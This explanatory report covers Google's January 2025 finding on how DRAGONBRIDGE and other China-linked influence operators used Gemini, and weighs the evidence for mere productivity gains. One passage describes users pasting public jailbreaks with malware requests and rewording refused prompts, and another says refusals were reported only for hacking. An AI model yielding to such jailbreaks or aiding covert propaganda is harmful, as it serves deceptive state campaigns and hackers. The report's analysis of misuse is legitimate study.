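# DRAGONBRIDGE and Chinese influence operators' use of Gemini: Google's January 2025 finding

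## What is DRAGONBRIDGE, and how had it used AI before the report?

On 29 January 2025 Google reported that three influence groups linked to China had been using Gemini, its AI chatbot. One of them, a network Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE, accounted for about three quarters of the activity. According to Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the groups used the chatbot mostly for general research, and DRAGONBRIDGE had it write articles or other content in only a handful of cases. Google concluded that AI had made everyone it studied, including hackers, more productive without giving them new capabilities.

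An influence operation is a coordinated and deceptive attempt to sway an online audience. Google calls it an "information operation", or IO, and gives as examples sockpuppet accounts (invented people whom one operator controls) and comment brigading, where a group floods a discussion. The deception is usually about who is speaking. An embassy that defends its government under its own name is doing ordinary publicity, but posting the same defence through a thousand invented citizens is an influence operation. Google counts hacking separately, and uses the term advanced persistent threats, or APTs, for government-backed groups that break into computer networks to spy or to destroy. An influence operator doesn't need to break into anything, and needs only accounts, material to post and an audience. Of these, DRAGONBRIDGE has always had plenty of accounts and material.

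The study came from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which combines Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG) with the intelligence team of Mandiant, a security company Google owns. Both teams had watched DRAGONBRIDGE for years before anyone looked at its Gemini prompts. Google removes most of the network's known YouTube channels and is also the main source of figures about them.

### Names and methods

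Graphika, a New York company that maps online networks, has been exposing the operation since 2019, when TAG also began tracking it. Graphika calls it Spamouflage, from "spam" and "camouflage", because the network spread large amounts of seemingly unrelated content alongside its disinformation (Fortune, 2024). Google also lists the alias "Spamouflage Dragon". In October 2022, Mandiant described DRAGONBRIDGE's videos about that year's US midterm elections.

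These names overlap in meaning but are not exact synonyms. The security firm Recorded Future tracks a network it calls Empire Dragon. Its 2023 report, *Empire Dragon Accelerates Covert Information Operations, Converges with Russian Narratives*, described some overlap with Mandiant's DRAGONBRIDGE but only limited overlap with Graphika's Spamouflage. (The summary of that document attaches each name to the wrong company.) Each investigator defines the network from the accounts it sees, so a finding about "Spamouflage" on one platform may not cover exactly the same operators as a finding about "DRAGONBRIDGE" on another.

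DRAGONBRIDGE runs thousands of accounts at any given time. According to *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*, a review Google published in January 2023, the operators buy Google accounts in bulk from sellers who create them for profit. Some of the accounts had been used in money-making schemes and then lay dormant before posting DRAGONBRIDGE videos. Buying accounts this way means the operators can treat them as disposable.

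Most of what the accounts post has no political message. It consists of clips of animals, landscapes, food and sport, often with blurry pictures, garbled audio and bad translations. One video still contained "Lorem Ipsum" placeholder text. Google calls this material misdirecting spam.

A small fraction of accounts post about politics, mainly for Chinese speakers, with some material in English and other languages. Taiwan is a constant subject. Before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in the summer of 2022, the network posted attacks on her, her family and her finances. When the Chinese military began drills around the island in early August, the accounts switched to militaristic videos calling on Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, to "surrender". During those weeks they used uniform hashtags and titles and dropped their usual filler, and Google noted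 that this behaviour was unusually coherent.

The other big theme is division in the United States. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, a TAG update, traced this theme through several election cycles. In 2020 the network criticised both presidential candidates, and in 2022 one of its videos presented voting as a waste of time. In May 2024 it took up the student protests over the Israel-Hamas war, contrasting American talk of free speech with footage of police detaining students. Up to then the network had not openly backed a candidate in a US election. A third theme is personal attacks on critics of Beijing. Recorded Future counted over 750 posts by Empire Dragon accounts against the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui and his supporters.

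The operators work fast. Graphika attributed more than 1,400 unique videos to the network between February 2020 and January 2021, and reported in *Spamouflage Breakout* that they typically reacted to world events within 36 hours. One used 17-hour-old footage of the US Capitol riot.

### Removals and audience

Google has published figures under the DRAGONBRIDGE name for two full years and one quarter. It counts "instances" of activity, which include YouTube channels and Blogger blogs. The table's totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the monthly channel removals reported in Google's quarterly bulletins.

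| Period | What Google removed | Audience of the removed channels |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 50,000 instances, including 53,177 YouTube channels | 58% had no subscribers; 42% of videos had no views and 83% had fewer than 100 |
| 2023 | Over 65,000 instances, including over 57,000 YouTube channels | 80% had no subscribers; 30% of videos had no views and over 65% had fewer than 100 |
| January to March 2024 | Over 10,000 instances | – |
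| 2025 | 45,225 YouTube channels | – |
| January to June 2026 | 15,125 YouTube channels | – |

The bulletins list removals from an "ongoing investigation" into a single network linked to the People's Republic of China (PRC). The network posts in Chinese and English about China and US foreign affairs, and it is very probably DRAGONBRIDGE, though the bulletins do not use that name. In a late 2020 bulletin, Google used the same wording for channels full of Chinese-language spam about music, entertainment and cooking, and credited leads from Graphika and from FireEye, which then owned Mandiant.

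On that reading, Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) puts removals at 15,876 channels in the first quarter of 2025, and later issues give 7,735 for the second quarter, 11,514 for the third and 10,100 for the fourth. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) gives 5,952 and its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives 9,173, so the total for the first half of 2026 was more than a third below that for the first half of 2025. This drop doesn't establish that the network became less active, because monthly removals vary widely (105 in November 2025, 6,280 in December) and depend on Google's detection as well as the network's activity.

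DRAGONBRIDGE got almost no engagement (views, likes, comments and shares from real users) on YouTube or Blogger. When a video did attract comments, most came from other DRAGONBRIDGE accounts. Google's figures are biased toward low engagement because they cover only channels that Google caught, and a channel that disappears early has little time to find viewers. But others saw the same pattern elsewhere. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote that the network struggled to get beyond "its own (fake) echo chamber", as Fortune (2023) reported, and Recorded Future found that Empire Dragon consistently failed to attract real people.

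Butler reported that in 2023 Mandiant saw a small part of the operation get more engagement than the rest, mostly on X (formerly Twitter). Accounts there posed as US residents, copied posts from real people and joined "follow trains", in which users agree to follow one another. Graphika traced more accounts posing as Americans to the network before the 2024 presidential election. Even this engagement was limited, though it seemed to come from genuine users.

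### Who runs it

Most of the public evidence linking DRAGONBRIDGE to the Chinese state dates from 2023. That April, US prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a complaint against 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, describes a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group. Its members allegedly created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites to harass dissidents and spread propaganda on topics chosen by ministry headquarters. Investigators obtained a guide for new members on opening accounts with temporary email addresses and posting without appearing to "flood" a platform. The group allegedly rewarded officers who ran several personas without getting caught. An FBI affidavit describes shifts of four to ten officers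 working around the clock, according to SC Media.

No court has tested these allegations. Prosecutors believe all the defendants live in China, and all remain at large. The complaint does not mention Spamouflage. The connection to Spamouflage comes from private researchers and a Meta spokesperson, who told CNN that the social media activity in the complaint is part of the network.

Four months later, Meta announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) that it could for the first time tie scattered clusters of activity on more than 50 apps to one operation. It linked that operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted 'largest known cross-platform' China-linked disinformation campaign*. Meta's *Q2 2023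 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) adds that the operators were in different parts of China but appeared to receive their internet access and content from a central source, which looks much more like an organisation than a crowd of patriotic volunteers.

Together, this evidence makes it likely that the state directs at least a large part of the network. The chain of command is much less clear. A link to people "associated with" the police does not show which office gives the orders, or whether the police run every cluster themselves or leave some to contractors. Investigators therefore word their conclusions cautiously. Google describes the network as "linked to" the PRC, and Recorded Future refers to a "likely" state-aligned operator. Graphika called the operation "pro-Chinese" in early 2023, but by September 2024 its chief intelligence officer, Jack Stubbs, was describing it without qualification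 as run by Chinese state actors.

### AI presenters, video and images

DRAGONBRIDGE was using generative AI more than two years before Google published its Gemini findings. In late 2022, Graphika found two videos from Wolf News, a news outlet that almost certainly did not exist. One accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of Chinese-American cooperation for the world economy. Graphika's analysts at first thought the news anchor in each video was a paid actor.

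A reverse image search found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos in several languages. In one, an advertisement for freight brokers, the male anchor introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. The analysts then found both faces, named Anna and Jason, in the catalogue of Synthesia, a British company that sells AI-generated presenters for corporate videos. Synthesia's rules barred political content. Graphika wrote in *Deepfake It Till You Make It* that it had never before seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people. None of the videos it identified from the network got more than 300 views.

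Butler lists later experiments with AI-generated images that showed US leaders in a bad light, which Mandiant reported in March 2023, and with another artificial presenter that May. The largest case came in the days before Taiwan's election of 13 January 2024, when DRAGONBRIDGE posted thousands of videos and comments promoting a false "secret history" of President Tsai. The videos used synthetic voices and AI-generated hosts, some of which looked realistic at first glance while others were obviously cartoons. Almost no real users engaged with the campaign, and Taiwanese newspapers that covered it noted the low view counts.

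In January 2025, after another year of such videos, Google concluded that AI-generated video and images had not brought DRAGONBRIDGE significantly more engagement from real viewers. Google gave no figures comparing AI-generated videos with ordinary ones, and it shut down the channels as soon as it found them, so its conclusion describes a network with almost no audience and doesn't measure what AI adds. The better-performing accounts on X complicate the conclusion slightly, because they also used AI-generated images. But they combined those images with fake American personas and text copied from real people, and nobody has separated the effect of the images from that of the other tactics.

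AI did make production cheap. Synthesia could produce a video in minutes, and its subscriptions started at $30 a month, so Graphika named efficiency as the main benefit to the people behind Wolf News. Graphika similarly concluded in *Cheap Tricks*, its later review of several AI-assisted operations, that production had become faster and larger in scale while quality stayed low.

The new anchors' English scripts were still full of grammatical errors, and the phrasing in the Taiwan videos was awkward enough to suggest machine translation. A chatbot, unlike an avatar, might fix these problems. Recorded Future predicted in August 2023 that better multilingual language models would likely help networks like Empire Dragon overcome their poor content and clumsy translations. In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had caught Spamouflage using its models.

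## What did Google find Chinese influence operators doing with Gemini?

Google found DRAGONBRIDGE on Gemini by starting from groups it already knew, not by searching for suspicious prompts. GTIG tracks state-linked hackers and propagandists through what Google calls "technical signals" about the groups and their infrastructure. It compared those signals with activity on Google's own platforms to work out which Gemini use came from which group. Analysts then reviewed the prompts, partly by reading them and partly with the help of a language model. Joyce (2025), a vice president who speaks for Google's threat intelligence arm, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that analysts likewise track known actors first and then investigate how those actors try to use Gemini.

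The order matters because many of the prompts look innocent on their own. One group of Chinese hackers asked for help with impacket, a Python toolkit for network protocols that people commonly use for harmless purposes, and Google judged the request malicious because of what it knew about the group. A North Korean group asked about average salaries and jobs on LinkedIn. Influence operators are even harder to recognise from their questions, since a student could also ask about a Taiwanese politician's record on China. The finding therefore depends on Google having identified the users correctly.

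GTIG wanted to know how these groups were using AI in their operations and whether any had developed a new AI-enabled technique. It looked only at the Gemini web application, the chatbot people use in a browser.

Google's study refers to "the period of analysis" without giving dates. A Google spokesperson said the research took place over the course of 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. That dates the research, not the prompts, but Google's November 2025 follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, mentions a baseline of AI use "observed in 2024", so the prompts very probably date from that year too.

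### Mostly questions, few articles

DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for about three quarters of the activity of the three PRC-linked groups. Google does not name the other two or describe them separately.

Most of the activity was general research, on topics ranging from the features of social media platforms to subjects of strategic interest to the Chinese government. Operators asked about current events and politics abroad, with a focus on the United States and Taiwan, and they wanted to assess the impact and risk of certain events. DRAGONBRIDGE generated articles or other content in only a "handful of cases". Google doesn't give the total number of prompts, so the share that involved drafting is unknown.

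Short accounts of the study tend to leave this out. SiliconANGLE ran a news story on the day of publication headlined *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research and content generation* (2025). That headline is defensible for all the actors taken together, but misleading if applied to the Chinese influence groups.

The confusion probably comes from Google's executive summary, which covers Chinese and Russian influence operators in one sentence and gives "general research and content creation" as the primary use for both. In its fuller account of each country's groups, Google lists content creation among the Russians' main uses but names only general research as the primary use for the Chinese. Its overview of all the influence operators is consistent with this, and says the pro-China groups generated articles or content "in a few cases". The fuller account is the better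 guide because it covers the Chinese groups separately.

### What the answers could have been for

Google published 13 example uses for the three Chinese groups together, and ties only general research and the handful of articles to DRAGONBRIDGE by name. DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for about three quarters of the activity, so it is the most likely source of any one example. The odds may differ from three in four, though, because Google picked the examples and may have preferred unusual ones. Google also doesn't explain what the operators wanted from most of these requests, so their purpose can only be inferred from how such networks behave elsewhere.

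Just over half the examples are of political or social research. Operators asked about Taiwanese politicians and their actions toward China, and about US political figures and their attitudes to China. They also looked up particular countries, organisations and people, and particular countries' relations with China.

The most obvious use for this information is as raw material for attacks. DRAGONBRIDGE had attacked Nancy Pelosi in 2022 and Tsai Ing-wen in 2024, and even a crude attack needs a few facts about its target. A politician's record on China might also help operators decide whom to attack. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, similarly judged in *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025) that the operators would likely use the results on the United States and Taiwan in their operations.

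The network's working habits fit this reading. Butler described its political posts as either quick reactions to breaking news or material prepared for events it expected. A writer could use a chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar country in minutes, and the questions about the impact and risk of events might have helped with planning. The answers might equally have gone into a routine briefing for a superior, since evidence from 2023 suggests that Chinese police officers run part of the network, and some of them presumably have to write reports.

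The operators also researched topics that are sensitive for the Chinese government. Google's example is the "five poisons", the Communist Party's label for five groups it regards as threats: supporters of independence for Taiwan, Tibet and the Uyghur region of Xinjiang, followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, and democracy activists. Background on these groups could help an operator write propaganda or harass an individual. An operator might also want to know what foreigners can read about subjects that China censors.

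Research into foreign press coverage of China could also have served several purposes. FDD thought operators were probably trying to gauge how target audiences saw Beijing. Press coverage is a rough guide to public opinion, though, and the same search could find articles to quote or rebut, or show whether anyone had noticed a campaign, as Taiwanese newspapers did with the "secret history" videos. In another case, an operator had Gemini summarise a video, which would save time for anyone who monitors foreign media.

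In two technical examples, operators used Gemini to compare the functions and features of social media platforms, and asked it to explain technical concepts and suggest useful tools. The comparison is plausibly useful because Meta had traced the wider operation across more than 50 apps, each with its own formats and rules. FDD suggested that knowing the features would let operators choose the best platform for a given campaign. Its analysts also argued that Google's findings showed AI helping people plan, while public discussion had concentrated on AI as a way to produce convincing content quickly. That is a fair reading of the requests, but Google describes no campaign that followed from one of these comparisons.

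Google lists translating and summarising text "between Chinese and other languages" among the uses of Gemini. Translating out of Chinese could improve the network's clumsy foreign-language text, its best-known weakness, whereas translating into Chinese would mainly help operators follow foreign news. Google doesn't say how much of each operators did, so the example doesn't establish that Gemini was improving the network's posts.

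Google describes the subjects of the draft articles only as "the use of AI and social movements in specific regions". An article on a social movement would suit DRAGONBRIDGE's interest in protest and division abroad, and articles on any subject could fill a blog or a fake news site. Google doesn't say whether the operators published any of the drafts.

Google also lists summarizing a film trailer about a Chinese dissident as content creation, but it lists summarizing a video's main points as research. The two tasks are nearly the same, so the boundary between research and drafting is less clear than the category names suggest. The trailer summary could have been text for a post attacking the film, or a note to tell someone in an office in China that the film existed.

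The last example is a company profile for a media company. Google classes this as creating a persona, which implies that the company was invented or that someone wanted a cover identity. Pro-Beijing campaigns had already used fake news outlets. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on firms that created websites in bulk to imitate local news outlets, mixing local stories with material from Chinese state media. One Malaysian marketing firm used more than 200 sites to spread pro-Beijing material, including articles from DRAGONBRIDGE. A site like this needs a company profile for its "About us" page, which a chatbot can write in seconds. Google does not connect the profile to any particular site or to DRAGONBRIDGE.

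### Iran and Russia

Iranian influence groups used Gemini far more than the Chinese ones did, and for a wider range of tasks.

| Country | Influence groups using Gemini | Shares reported by Google | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | Three quarters of all influence-operation prompts | Writing and rewriting text, translation and localisation, research |
| Russia | 4 | Half of Russian activity from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, about 40% from actors linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin's former organisations | Research, content creation, translation |
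| China | 3 | About three quarters of Chinese activity from DRAGONBRIDGE | Research |

KRYMSKYBRIDGE is Google's name for an operation linked to a Russian consulting firm that works for the Russian government. Prigozhin, who died in 2023, was the oligarch behind the Wagner mercenary group and a well-known "troll farm" in St Petersburg.

The Iranian requests look much more like what most people imagine AI propaganda to be. Operators asked for text criticising a government minister and for a report critical of Bahrain. They had Gemini rewrite passages on immigration and crime in a chosen style or tone, and asked for translations that sounded like a native English speaker had written them. Some asked for catchy video titles and hashtags that would create urgency, or for text that would rank well in search engines.

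The Russian groups also mostly did research, on subjects from the war in Ukraine to the subscription plans of online services. But they also rewrote article titles to attract more attention, developed content strategies for different platforms and regions, and brainstormed a public relations campaign with visual designs. They were particularly interested in AI itself, including how to build an online chatbot. Google thought this might mean they wanted AI systems on infrastructure they controlled.

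None of the Chinese examples is quite like this. Google gives "biased text" its own heading for Iran but not for China, and none of the Chinese examples is a request for ways to attract more readers. Their absence from the examples is a little surprising, given how small DRAGONBRIDGE's audience is. However, Google published only selected examples, so the Chinese groups may have made such requests too.

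Google's fractions also put a ceiling on how much of the influence operators' Gemini use could have come from DRAGONBRIDGE. Iran accounts for three quarters of the prompts. Google mentions no influence groups from countries other than Iran, China and Russia, so China and Russia share the remaining quarter. Russia's share is more than zero, which leaves China with less than a quarter. DRAGONBRIDGE made about three quarters of the Chinese total, and its share of all the prompts is therefore below

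3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or about 19%.

The true figure could be much lower. If China and Russia had split their quarter of the prompts evenly, DRAGONBRIDGE would have made 3/32 of the total, or about 9%. An average Iranian group made the same share, since eight groups made three quarters of the prompts. DRAGONBRIDGE may therefore have been a fairly ordinary user of Gemini, even though Google calls it the most prolific influence actor it tracks.

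Multiplying the two fractions works only if "activity", the word Google uses in its figure for the Chinese groups, means prompts rather than accounts or sessions. Google uses such terms loosely, giving Iran three quarters of "all use" in one place and three quarters of "all prompts" in another. The fractions are also round numbers. If Iran accounted for 70% of all prompts and DRAGONBRIDGE for 80% of the Chinese ones, the ceiling would rise to 24%.

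### The Chinese hacking groups

These figures exclude China's hackers. Google saw hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including over 20 groups backed by China. Among hackers, Iran and China together had the highest volume of use, so China's place in the influence figures is weak evidence of its overall use of Gemini.

The hackers, by contrast, made requests that Google compared to those of an IT administrator trying to automate or troubleshoot everyday tasks. One group asked how to silently install a Microsoft Outlook plug-in on every computer in a network, and how to find the internet addresses of the network's administrators. Others researched the US military, collected the network ranges of US government bodies, or looked for the domain names of targets, mostly government agencies, in eight countries.

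Much of the press coverage was about the hacking groups. Slashdot's *Chinese and Iranian Hackers Are Using US AI Products To Bolster Cyberattacks* quotes a Wall Street Journal story on the "dozens of hacking groups" that had turned to Gemini for help with malicious code and research into targets. Google does not attribute any such requests to DRAGONBRIDGE or the other two influence groups.

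## Why did Google see only productivity gains, and how was that judgement received?

Google reached the same conclusion about hackers and propagandists. It wrote that AI let them "move faster and at higher volume" but had not brought "disruptive change", and that the language models available at the time were unlikely on their own to give anyone a breakthrough.

Google based its judgement on what people asked Gemini to do. Someone can use a chatbot to speed up a campaign they would run anyway, for example by having it write a phishing email, or they can instruct an AI system to commit the harmful act itself, such as finding and stealing private data. Almost everything Google's analysts saw was of the first kind. Users wanted help with research, writing and troubleshooting, and the analysts found no sign that anyone had developed a new capability.

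Attempts to get around Gemini's rules were unoriginal too. A few users pasted in publicly available "jailbreaks" (prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions) and added a request for malware. Others reworded a refused request or sent it again. Google says none of these attempts worked.

Much of this reasoning is about hacking. Google compared the usefulness of AI for skilled users with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits for breaking into networks. When TechTarget asked about new techniques, GTIG answered that hackers had been researching published methods of avoiding detection and moving through a network. It gave no similar account of whether propagandists had invented any techniques.

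A new capability is also harder to define in propaganda than in hacking. A hacker who finds an unknown software flaw clearly has something new. An operator with poor English who gets a chatbot to write an article that reads as if an American wrote it has done something they couldn't do alone. But their organisation could have hired a translator, so it has only saved money. Google doesn't say whether it is comparing Gemini's help with what the operator could do alone or with everything a state could pay people to do. If it means the second, nearly any use of a chatbot counts as a productivity gain, and the verdict is unlikely to be wrong but not very informative.

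Google inferred the productivity gains from the kind of help people requested rather than measuring them. It gives no figures for how long tasks took with and without Gemini, or for whether DRAGONBRIDGE posted more as a result. The inference is reasonable for code or translation but less so for simple questions. Google noted that North Korean hackers who asked about South Korean nuclear plants could easily have found the same facts through an ordinary online search. The same may be true of much of what DRAGONBRIDGE asked about Taiwanese and American politics, in which case Gemini saved its operators a few minutes at a time.

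### What the evidence can support

Google published shares of prompts but not the total number, which makes its claim about productivity hard to judge. Fifty questions in a year would make no difference to a network that loses tens of thousands of YouTube channels annually, but fifty thousand might. The total matters much less for the claim that nobody gained a new capability, since one clear counterexample would refute it however many prompts there were.

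The study also covers only the Gemini web application. Anyone who wanted to produce articles in bulk would more likely connect a program directly to a model than type requests into a browser, so Google was looking where mass production was least likely to show up. DRAGONBRIDGE had already used another company's AI for its video presenters, and it could have drafted text elsewhere while using Gemini much like a search engine. In that case, "mostly research" would describe only the network's use of Gemini, not its use of AI in general. Google raised a similar possibility about Russian hackers, who hardly appeared in its data and might have preferred Russian tools, models on their own machines or other Western chatbots. In its defence, Google states clearly which product it studied and does not present the finding as a survey of Chinese propagandists' AI use.

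Google could only study groups it had identified, and careful operators are harder to identify than careless ones. This is a modest problem for the finding on DRAGONBRIDGE, because Google has tracked the network since 2019 and knows many of its accounts, but it is more serious for the general verdict. As Graphika recalls, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted in January 2023 that language models would increase the number of actors running influence operations. A study that starts from known groups can't test that prediction, because it would miss any newcomers.

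Google did not report tracing any text from Gemini into published posts. Tracing would be nearly impossible where operators used Gemini for research, because a fact about a politician looks the same wherever it came from. It might have been feasible for the handful of draft articles, because Google owns Blogger and YouTube and was already removing DRAGONBRIDGE's material from both. The only evidence about audiences concerns AI-generated video and images, which came from other tools, so it can't show whether operators who researched a subject with Gemini wrote better posts.

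The evidence on safeguards is even weaker. Google says Gemini withheld content that would have made adversaries more capable, but the refusals and failures it describes all involve hacking, including requests for a tool to knock websites offline, ways to phish Gmail users and help reverse engineering a security product. Google describes no case in which Gemini refused to help with propaganda. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that hackers could get plenty of useful code without breaking a model's rules. This applies even more to influence operators, since a request to summarise a video would be harmless from almost anyone else. Closing accounts is more practical than relying on refusals. Google says it disrupted the activity of actors who misused Gemini, but it does not give numbers or say whether DRAGONBRIDGE came back.

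Finally, Google was judging its own product and had an interest in finding that Gemini gave hostile governments nothing new. Nobody outside the company can check the prompts. But access to those prompts is also the study's main strength. Outsiders usually have to infer AI use from what a network publishes, so they would miss questions that never led to a post, which make up most of the DRAGONBRIDGE finding.

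Other assessments reached similar conclusions. FDD noted that OpenAI had reported no meaningful increase in audiences for the operations it caught, and that a US intelligence assessment in September 2024 found that AI had improved and accelerated parts of foreign influence operations without revolutionising them. FDD had reached a similar view of the 2024 US elections. OpenAI shares Google's commercial interest, but the intelligence agencies and FDD don't, so their agreement makes the general verdict more credible. It can't confirm what DRAGONBRIDGE did with Gemini.

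### The case that volume matters

Even if Google was right that AI brought only speed and volume, those may be most of what a propagandist wants. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes a widespread worry that AI could "supercharge" covert campaigns by making text cheap to mass-produce. One reason to take this worry seriously is that people become more likely to believe a claim when they see it repeatedly, which is known as the "illusory truth effect". *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could strengthen campaigns that now paste one message across many accounts. A high volume of posts can also drown out a conversation without convincing anyone.

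The best field evidence comes from a Russian operation. In *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Its journalists were fictional, and it helped spread invented stories about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false story that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

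Until 20 September 2023 the site copied its articles from other outlets, mainly the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, its articles had original wording but the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere that day, and one carried a stray notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards the US government and had used AI to score possible source articles for importance. The researchers had collected nearly everything on the site before it was exposed, so they could compare 22,889 articles from before and after the switch.

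| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier pre-AI months | 1 | 2.4 |
| Topic diversity (average entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The output figure is cautious. DC Weekly had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, so the researchers compared the new rate with the busier period before the slowdown.

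To measure diversity, they used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose by about 55%, which shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more subjects. The operators also began drawing on a wider range of sources, which supports the claim of greater breadth.

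For the last four rows, a language model scored how well articles from June and October 2023 fitted each description. Hamas attacked Israel in October, which could explain some of the change, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

They then tested whether quality had suffered. They picked ten articles on the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and included 880 participants in the analysis. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods persuaded people. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513).

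DC Weekly therefore more than doubled its output with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes at the site at the same time, such as in staffing, and they had no similar site without AI for comparison. Still, their study covers a real operation with a known starting date for its AI use and a measured change in output, which Google's study lacks.

The result applies only partly to DRAGONBRIDGE. DC Weekly's older articles were copied from other outlets, which had written them for their own readers, so the AI had a fairly high standard to match. DRAGONBRIDGE starts from clumsy translations, so a chatbot might improve its text as well as produce more of it. But survey participants read what researchers give them, whereas hardly anyone sees DRAGONBRIDGE's posts, and it already had plenty of posts before chatbots arrived.

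Later work on the same kind of Russian campaign shows how much depends on distribution. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), two of the DC Weekly researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, described a newer study of 11 false stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance from a campaign known as Storm-1516. Each story had a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had used in connection with Zelenskyy before, so the researchers could track it by counting posts on X that used the two together. In the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on the platform. Linvill argued that the campaign aimed to change what people talk about, whatever they believe.

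This is a good reason not to judge propaganda only by whether it changes minds. But the campaign relied on social media influencers to spread each story in communities ready to believe it. Eleven stories are not many, and DRAGONBRIDGE has mostly lacked that kind of access to real people.

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, draws a similar distinction in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. Her point about quality goes a little further than Google's "faster and at higher volume". Quality is probably the more important gain for DRAGONBRIDGE, because fluent posts might help the small part of the network that has found real readers on X, while another thousand unwatched videos would add little.

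### Reception

The press concentrated on hacking and mixed alarm with Google's more cautious verdict. Volz and McMillan, in the Wall Street Journal, opened with hackers using AI to "bolster their cyberattacks", but added that the groups seemed to treat Gemini more as a research assistant than as a strategic asset. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, wrote that hackers were using Gemini to "supercharge" attacks, and in the next paragraph that it had not meaningfully changed the kind of attacks they mounted. It gave the Chinese influence groups one sentence. Lazzaro's Fortune article, *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet* (2025), mentioned influence operations in passing and took all its Chinese examples from hacking. The VOA, Fortune and TechTarget articles do not name DRAGONBRIDGE.

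The outside experts in these stories mostly agreed with Google, but they too were discussing hacking. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told VOA that AI had sped up some things without being a "game changer" for attackers. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security expected AI to help attackers and defenders about equally, since both can use it to look for the same software flaws. That reassurance seems unlikely to apply to propaganda, which doesn't rely on software flaws that defenders could patch.

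FDD was unusual in focusing on influence operations. It urged US intelligence agencies to study how hostile states and groups such as Hezbollah might use AI next. If FDD is right that AI's role in planning is the important development, counts of posts and views are a poor measure of its contribution, because choosing a better target or platform needn't produce more posts.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, as saying that AI tools could help foreign actors plan operations and choose audiences. Warner called this "a significant evolution in the threat", whereas Google had classed similar requests as productivity gains. They disagree partly about what counts as new, but the tools had also improved between the two assessments. Google itself reported in November 2025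 that adversaries had moved beyond productivity gains, though it was referring to malware.

Chinese officials appear not to have responded publicly to the January 2025 study, but their replies to similar accusations suggest what they might have said. In June 2023 the government dismissed a US security firm's report on Chinese-linked hacking as "far-fetched and unprofessional", according to the Associated Press' *China calls Google’s hacking claims ‘far-fetched and unprofessional’* (2023). In March 2025, five weeks after Google's publication, the Chinese embassy in Ottawa rejected Canadian claims that China was using AI to create false information. Global Times' *Chinese embassy urges Canada to cease defamation of using AI* (2025) quotes an embassy spokesperson accusing Canada of having "fabricated falsehoods out of thin air".

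Google used the study to make a political case. Google's *AI and security* (2025), a page that collects its announcements from 29 January, presents the research alongside recommendations for policymakers and a post by Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs. In that post, *AI and the future of national security*, Walker took the absence of new capabilities to mean that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". To keep that lead, he wanted trade and export policies that would help American companies outcompete China in AI infrastructure, faster government purchasing of AI and cloud services, and closer cooperation between industry and government on cyber defence.

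The study gives some support to the last of these requests and very little to the other two, which would also benefit Google as a seller of AI and cloud services. It also does not show that defenders were ahead, since attackers can succeed with old methods. Walker's own examples of recent breaches, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, were hacking campaigns that US officials attribute to China. He made no proposal specifically about influence operations.

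## Do other companies' cases and Google's later reports agree?

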